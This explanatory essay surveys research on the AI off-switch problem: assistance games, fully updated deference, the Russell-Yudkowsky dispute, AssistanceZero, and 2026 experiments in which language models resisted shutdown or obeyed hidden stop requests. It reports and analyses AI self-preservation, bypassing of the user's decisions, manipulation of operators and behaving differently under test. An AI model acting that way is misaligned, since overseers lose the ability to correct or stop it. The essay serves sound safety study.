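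CIRL's ideal solution also assumes that people choose their actions to teach the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) tested this assumption using demonstrations from real people. Robots that wrongly assumed people were teaching inferred their reward functions less accurately than robots that wrongly assumed they weren't. Even when people were teaching, the robots that assumed so did no better. The experiment had no off switch, but it suggests that a robot should be slow to assume that people are teaching it.

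### The human sees what the robot sees

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. But a capable AI may have seen things that she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which each side knows something the other doesn't.

In their main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

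| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user must decide without knowing what kind of code it is. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern. She refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and agrees on version 2.0, so the average rises to 1.75. The assistant shares the user's aims, she makes no mistakes, and asking carries no penalty, yet the assistant still bypasses her half the time under the best arrangement. In a quarter of all cases, it runs code that she would have stopped if she had known what it was.

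This problem would go away if the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had written. She could then make every decision, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. But if the human can tell the AI everything she knows, the AI never needs to defer to her.

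Partial improvements in information or communication never lower the best achievable payoff, but they can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the user sees only the first digit, the best policy is for the assistant to ask every time, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. Asking every time would now give only 7/6. The extra information allows better combinations of decisions, and the best one happens to involve less asking.

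These results assume that the user draws the right conclusion from being asked. If she draws no conclusion, giving her more information can lower the payoff. An AI that could choose what she sees might then have an incentive to keep her less informed, which is a worse problem than occasionally failing to ask her.

One can fairly reply that the assistant bypasses the user only when this serves her, at least by the game's own measure. Garber and colleagues answer that the measure may leave out some of what she cares about, so a policy that maximises it may not be the one she would want. They leave open how often such cases arise outside examples designed to prove that they can. Still, the shutdown problem is most worrying for AIs that know far more than their overseers, and those AIs are the least able to pass on everything they know.

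### The robot wants to hear the answer

Even a robot with a correct model may prefer not to ask. Good's theorem about free information covers only agents that maximise expected value and are certain to revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that advanced AIs may not meet either condition.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. In risk-weighted expected utility, for example, an agent starts from the worst outcome and discounts its chances of doing better, perhaps by squaring them. Suppose a robot using this rule thinks an action is worth +20 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. To the robot, acting at once is worth $-10 + 0.9^2 \times 30$, or 14.3. It could first ask a human who answers wrongly 10% of the time. If she said no, the two outcomes would look equally likely, and the robot would be too cautious to act. Asking therefore leads to −10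 with probability 0.01, to 0 with probability 0.18 and to +20 with probability 0.81. The robot values that at $-10 + 0.99^2 \times 10 + 0.81^2 \times 20$, or 12.9, so it would rather act without asking.

A robot that maximised expected value would act whichever answer it heard, so it would lose nothing by asking. The cautious robot avoids asking because it foresees that a "no" would stop it. Agents that use a range of probabilities when they have little evidence can avoid information for similar reasons. Designers might still want AIs that are cautious in either of these ways, because many people are.

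Neth's other doubt is about updating. Exact Bayesian updating is too demanding for computers in complex settings, and a sophisticated AI would know that its own updating could go wrong. If it gives this any probability, then in some situation it maximises expected value by refusing free information. Such situations might be rare, which limits the result, but Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if the AI can change the world irreversibly.

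The more damaging objection is that the off-switch game may not achieve its purpose, which was to spare designers the task of writing down the right reward function. Once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, and Neth expects these to be just as hard to get right. An AI with strange starting beliefs might be so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it went ahead without asking, even if the plan turned the sky permanently orange.

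A robot might also value the information but get it elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that an AI with another source would disable its switch, learn what it needed and only then decide.

### Options that people cannot compare

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, argue that the robot's uncertainty is necessary when people make mistakes, but they don't claim that it is sufficient. In their version, the human first sends the robot a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with more or less butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she values each option. It then considers a new option and can adopt it, keep the status quo or let her decide.

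As in the original game, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never does best by deferring to her if she sometimes errs. For an uncertain robot, whether deferring is best depends on the numbers. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 choices that included some mistakes. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred. Robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes deferred, even when they used rough approximations. If communicating reduces the robot's payoff, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences bypasses her even if she never errs.

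Benavoli and colleagues criticise the earlier game-theoretic analysis for treating an irrational human as someone who wants the worst outcome. With two options this doesn't change the arithmetic, since the wrong choice is also the worst one. Their stronger complaint is that the robot in that analysis never learns from human behaviour.

Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), deals with choices in which neither option is better overall. In its example, an employee at an online shop has to decide whether to refund a customer. She cares about both the shop's money and its returns policy, and the two conflict. If she has to choose, she may weigh them slightly differently each time and so give different answers to the same question. This looks like error to the robot, and if the robot is certain of her preferences,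 it has a reason to bypass her even though she has made no mistake.

This matters in practice because developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, usually without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues would allow that reply and have the robot keep a separate score for each thing the person cares about. No alternative then beats deferring to a rational human on every score. This result is weaker than the original theorem, in which an uncertain robot prefers to defer. With separate scores, the robot has no ranking of its options if the scores conflict.

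Benavoli and colleagues also answer Neth. They argue that a robot can use ordinary Bayesian methods to learn preferences that are themselves incomplete, and that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty. They add that their model allows for human error from the start. This last point concedes a good deal, because their own result no longer guarantees deference when the human is prone to error. They also accept that the work of Garber and colleagues undermines the guarantees, including their own.

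For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues no longer rely on uncertainty alone. A fixed bonus for obeying the command would fail if the robot had enough tasks to do. If obeying earned 100 points and each task earned 10, eleven tasks would outweigh it. They propose instead that obeying the command should outrank any number of tasks, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in the title. The robot would compare tasks only among options that obey the command. They think designers should build this ranking in, because a robot could easily fail to learn it from examples of human choices. They leave how to implement it in a real system for later work.

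## Does the robot still defer once it has learned, and do today's AI systems work this way?

The video closes with a worry about an over-confident robot. Yudkowsky argues that even a robot that is still unsure may resist being switched off, because it expects to learn what it needs later. He calls this objection the problem of fully updated deference.

### A reason to study people instead

In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky accepts most of the off-switch game's assumptions. The robot is unsure which of several reward functions is right, and it believes that people's behaviour depends on which one is. No single outcome does well under all of them, so compromising is much worse than knowing which is right.

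In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a robot that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The robot rules out blue paperclips and gives the other two options a 50% probability each.

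An example with invented numbers shows what the robot should do next. The right product is worth 100 points if the robot makes it, but only 60 if people switch the robot off and make it themselves, because they do it less well. The wrong product is worth nothing, and finding out which product is right subtracts $c$ points.

| Robot's option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with blue paperclips | 0 |
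| Switch to red paperclips | 50 |
| Switch to yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Stay on, find out what they want, then make it | $100 - c$ |

Without the last option, the robot's best choice is to let people switch it off, even though they would do the job less well than it could. More uncertainty would give the robot more reason to defer. With ten candidates left, for example, a guess would be worth only 10 points.

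Yudkowsky's point is that the robot can take the last option, which beats shutting down unless finding out loses more than 40 points. Adding candidates helps only if it increases that loss. Once the robot has learned all it can, it acts on its own estimate and has no further reason to defer. It can foresee this before it has learned anything, so it already has a reason to protect itself from the switch.

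Making the robot believe that it can't learn what people want by watching them would not keep it deferring. It defers only because it thinks their behaviour reflects what they want, and if it thinks that, it can learn by watching them. If it believed their behaviour was uninformative, it would have no reason to defer to them, and would average over the possible goals and pursue the result like any fixed goal.

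Yudkowsky thinks a solution may need a robot that expects its own reasoning about its goal to be wrong, even after allowing for that expectation. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which an excellent predictor tells someone they will die in whichever city they choose, whether they stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He offers the comparison only as a lead for research.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded that a robot with another source of information might bypass people, and their model shows when it would gain by doing so. In the first example of the off-switch game, deferring to an owner who errs 5% of the time is worth 7.4. A robot that could discover the truth for itself would get 8, minus whatever it lost in discovering it, so it would bypass her if that loss were below 0.6. If she never erred, deferring would also be worth 8, and the robot would gain nothing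 by bypassing her.

The paperclip example also depends on people pressing the switch when, by the robot's standard, they shouldn't. If they shared that standard and understood that the robot planned to learn before acting, they would leave the robot on. If they press the switch anyway, either they are mistaken or the robot is pursuing something they don't want.

### Whether the robot learns the right thing

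Once a robot has learned what people really want, overriding them may do no harm by their own standards. If they want the last word, the robot will take that into account too. Hadfield-Menell accepted in his 2021 interview on AXRP that a robot wouldn't need an off switch if its designers had set up its learning correctly and it had truly resolved its uncertainty. Yudkowsky agrees, writing that if designers had a learning rule that reliably arrived at human values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked.

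People want a switch because the learning rule might be wrong. Alexander imagines programmers who succeed only in making an AI care about their favourite colour. The AI plans to cover the universe with paperclips of that colour, which it guesses is blue. When they try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour, hears that it is red, and makes red paperclips instead. This AI is uncertain and learns from people, but every goal it considers possible is a disaster. Carey's robot with the sign error has the same problem.

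Such an AI would also resist attempts to repair its learning rule, just as a robot with a fixed goal resists attempts to replace that goal. But according to Arbital, a wrong goal need not lead to conflict if its best outcome also happens to be best for people, if the goal is a limited task that needs few resources, or if the robot expects to lose more by fighting than by giving way.

### Russell's replies

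Alexander was describing a dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Yudkowsky and Russell both responded, and Astral Codex Ten published the exchange.

Russell objected that MIRI's AI is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He argued that a robot that starts with a broad range of possibilities and narrows them gradually would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can now state would leave the robot's average estimate far from human values.

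Russell also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action. By the logic of the off-switch game, the robot should announce that it plans to keep observing and let people object, unless it already knows what they will decide. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. This reply works if people never press the switch by mistake but weakens quickly if they do. In the earlier example, a robot 98% sure that its action was good stopped deferring once people erred more than about 4% of the time.

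The two also disagreed about small errors. Russell argued that if a robot's goal were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. That is true if the 0.1% measures how much people lose. But a goal can match people's wishes on almost everything and still be disastrous to maximise. Miles made this argument with the example of a list of 20 items that leaves out a 21st.

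Alexander declined to side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky was right if an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing could correct, and that Russell was right otherwise.

Russell and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on whether CHAI had made progress. Alexander had complained that its approach replaces the problem of writing down what people want with the problem of writing down a rule for learning it. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm is a real advance over guessing. Yudkowsky granted that a learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human wishes. But he saw this as progress towards an AI that needs no off switch, and argued that a robot with a flawed rule would still resist being switched off.

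### Can the robot run out of things to learn?

On AXRP, Filan put a version of the objection to Hadfield-Menell, saying that a robot must eventually learn all it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not happen if people's preferences change over time. He also said that working out what one wants takes effort, so even in the ideal arrangement people wouldn't tell the robot everything. Changing preferences give the robot a lasting reason to listen. The point about effort is a weaker defence, because the robot Yudkowsky describes also stops learning while it is still unsure.

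New situations can also give a robot new reasons for doubt. Hadfield-Menell described a robot that encounters lava after its designers wrote its reward function with dirt paths and grass in mind. The value they gave lava made no difference to the robot's behaviour in training, so the robot has good reason to distrust it. But a robot that maximises its average reward might still drive across the lava. To make it hold back, its designers would have to make it cautious and tell it what to do when in doubt.

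He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational agents in the limit. Not building them avoids Yudkowsky's conclusion, but then the off-switch theorem no longer applies, because it is about a robot that maximises expected reward.

Some researchers think the objection is weak. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one commenter did not find it very compelling, but agreed that uncertainty matters only while the robot still has something to learn. A defender of CIRL can argue that the real problems are starting assumptions that exclude the truth and competition that favours effective AIs over ones with accurate beliefs. That is fair, but many researchers wanted a corrigible AI in case they got its values wrong. If a robot reliably defers only when its learning rule is sound, its deference gives no protection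 when the rule is unsound.

A designer with a sound rule could also use it more safely by running it in a system with no power to act and inspecting what that system had learned before giving the result to a capable robot.

### A working assistant in Minecraft

Alexander reported a more basic complaint from MIRI that nobody knew how to build this kind of uncertainty into a modern AI. Russell replied that this was true only of AIs based on deep learning (training large neural networks). He noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, is partly an old-fashioned search program.

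*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended AlphaZero to assistance games. Russell and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, were on the team. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan of the house. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

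A standard reinforcement learning method barely helped the player, because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the player's next actions, and a search program uses those predictions to plan.

To train the AssistanceZero assistant, the researchers needed a simulated player who behaved like a real one. They recorded five people building houses, and the simulation that worked best combined imitating those people with planning. With it, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots at an early stage, built 3%. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness,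 the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0.

The assistant also learned from being corrected. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. A CIRL robot is meant to learn in the same way when a person reaches for its stop button.

The incentive depended on the assistant and the player sharing the reward. While trying to improve the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from acting.

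The experiment had no off switch. It also did not test the question that divides Russell and Yudkowsky, because every goal in the game is an arrangement of blocks and the assistant can always represent the right one. Yudkowsky had already granted that programs can pursue precise goals in artificial worlds that their programmers fully understand. Research on assistance games continues but still relies on strong assumptions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, the human and the robot both know the starting probabilities of the human's possible goals.

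### How developers train language models

Developers don't generally build language models as players in an assistance game. They train a model first to predict text and then to imitate good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

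This process doesn't require the language model to keep track of what its user might want. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding replies one at a time discourages the model from asking clarifying questions, and that it can learn to mislead people if misleading answers get good ratings. Benavoli and colleagues add that standard neural networks, like the simulated robots that never deferred, make a single prediction without estimating how wrong it might be.

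Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a language model in an assistance game instead. A second model would play a user with a hidden task, and a third would judge whether the conversation had completed it. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell doubted that building current systems this way would by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because their inference methods couldn't track the necessary uncertainty. He saw assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis.

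Developers can also directly train a model to defer. *The Veto Variable* discusses a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, which might produce a model that stays willing to be corrected. Such a model wouldn't need to be unsure of its goal, but it might not defer in situations unlike those it was trained on.

### Do language models stop when told to?

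Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

An instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. In a separate study, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Explaining the reason for the shutdown also worked.

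Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of tests in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents doing programming work. They tested seven models with six versions of the request, at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone or refuse, and it could first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

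Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two standard sets of programming tasks. The failure rate was 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid an unauthorised request to stop inside data the model was reading. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

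| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Obeyed a hidden, unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

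When models had no way to check who was asking, those that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey unauthorised ones. Stopping for anyone makes a model easy to sabotage, but distrusting every request may lead it to ignore its operator.

Doubt about the request explains only some of the failures. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant responses, but put the task first in 22%. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motivation.

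None of these rates directly tests the off-switch theorem, which is about an ideal agent. A language model may stop just because it was trained to, or carry on because it mistook the request for a trick. But the tests do show that a confirmed request from the operator doesn't always stop the models people use.

The tests could also miss the kind of resistance that worried Miles most. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant. The tests covered only goals given in the models' instructions, not unwanted goals they might have acquired in training. The models may also have behaved better because they detected signs of a test. Two other AI models rated how likely the transcripts were to come from a test, giving average scores of 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for the developers' sessions.

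### How serious is the problem?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neither the experiments nor the theory yet shows that dangerous AIs would be hard to switch off. The maths test involved no serious harm, and one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions. In theory, staying on helps an agent achieve almost any single goal, but an agent may have many goals, and a catastrophe would ruin a lot of them.

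Thorstad also responds to a theorem of Thornley's that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its stop button from being pressed if it expects to do better by staying on. He argues that an urgent request to stop can change what the agent expects, because the request is evidence that carrying on risks disaster. He credits this point to CIRL. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something foul but drops it when told to.

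He accepts that this reply fails if an agent is badly confused about human wishes or doesn't care about them, but he thinks those who expect such agents need to justify that expectation. Yudkowsky offers one such argument. If an agent has finished learning and settled on the wrong goal, a warning gives it no information that would change its mind.

Thorstad also worries that some proposed solutions make AIs less useful. Thornley and his collaborators train simple agents to have no preference about how long they operate, so they have no reason to resist shutdown. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can collect more coins if it first presses a button that gives it more time. A fully neutral agent presses the button only half the time, no matter how many extra coins it could collect. Thorstad thinks designers should find out how likely dangerous resistance is before they accept losses like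 that.
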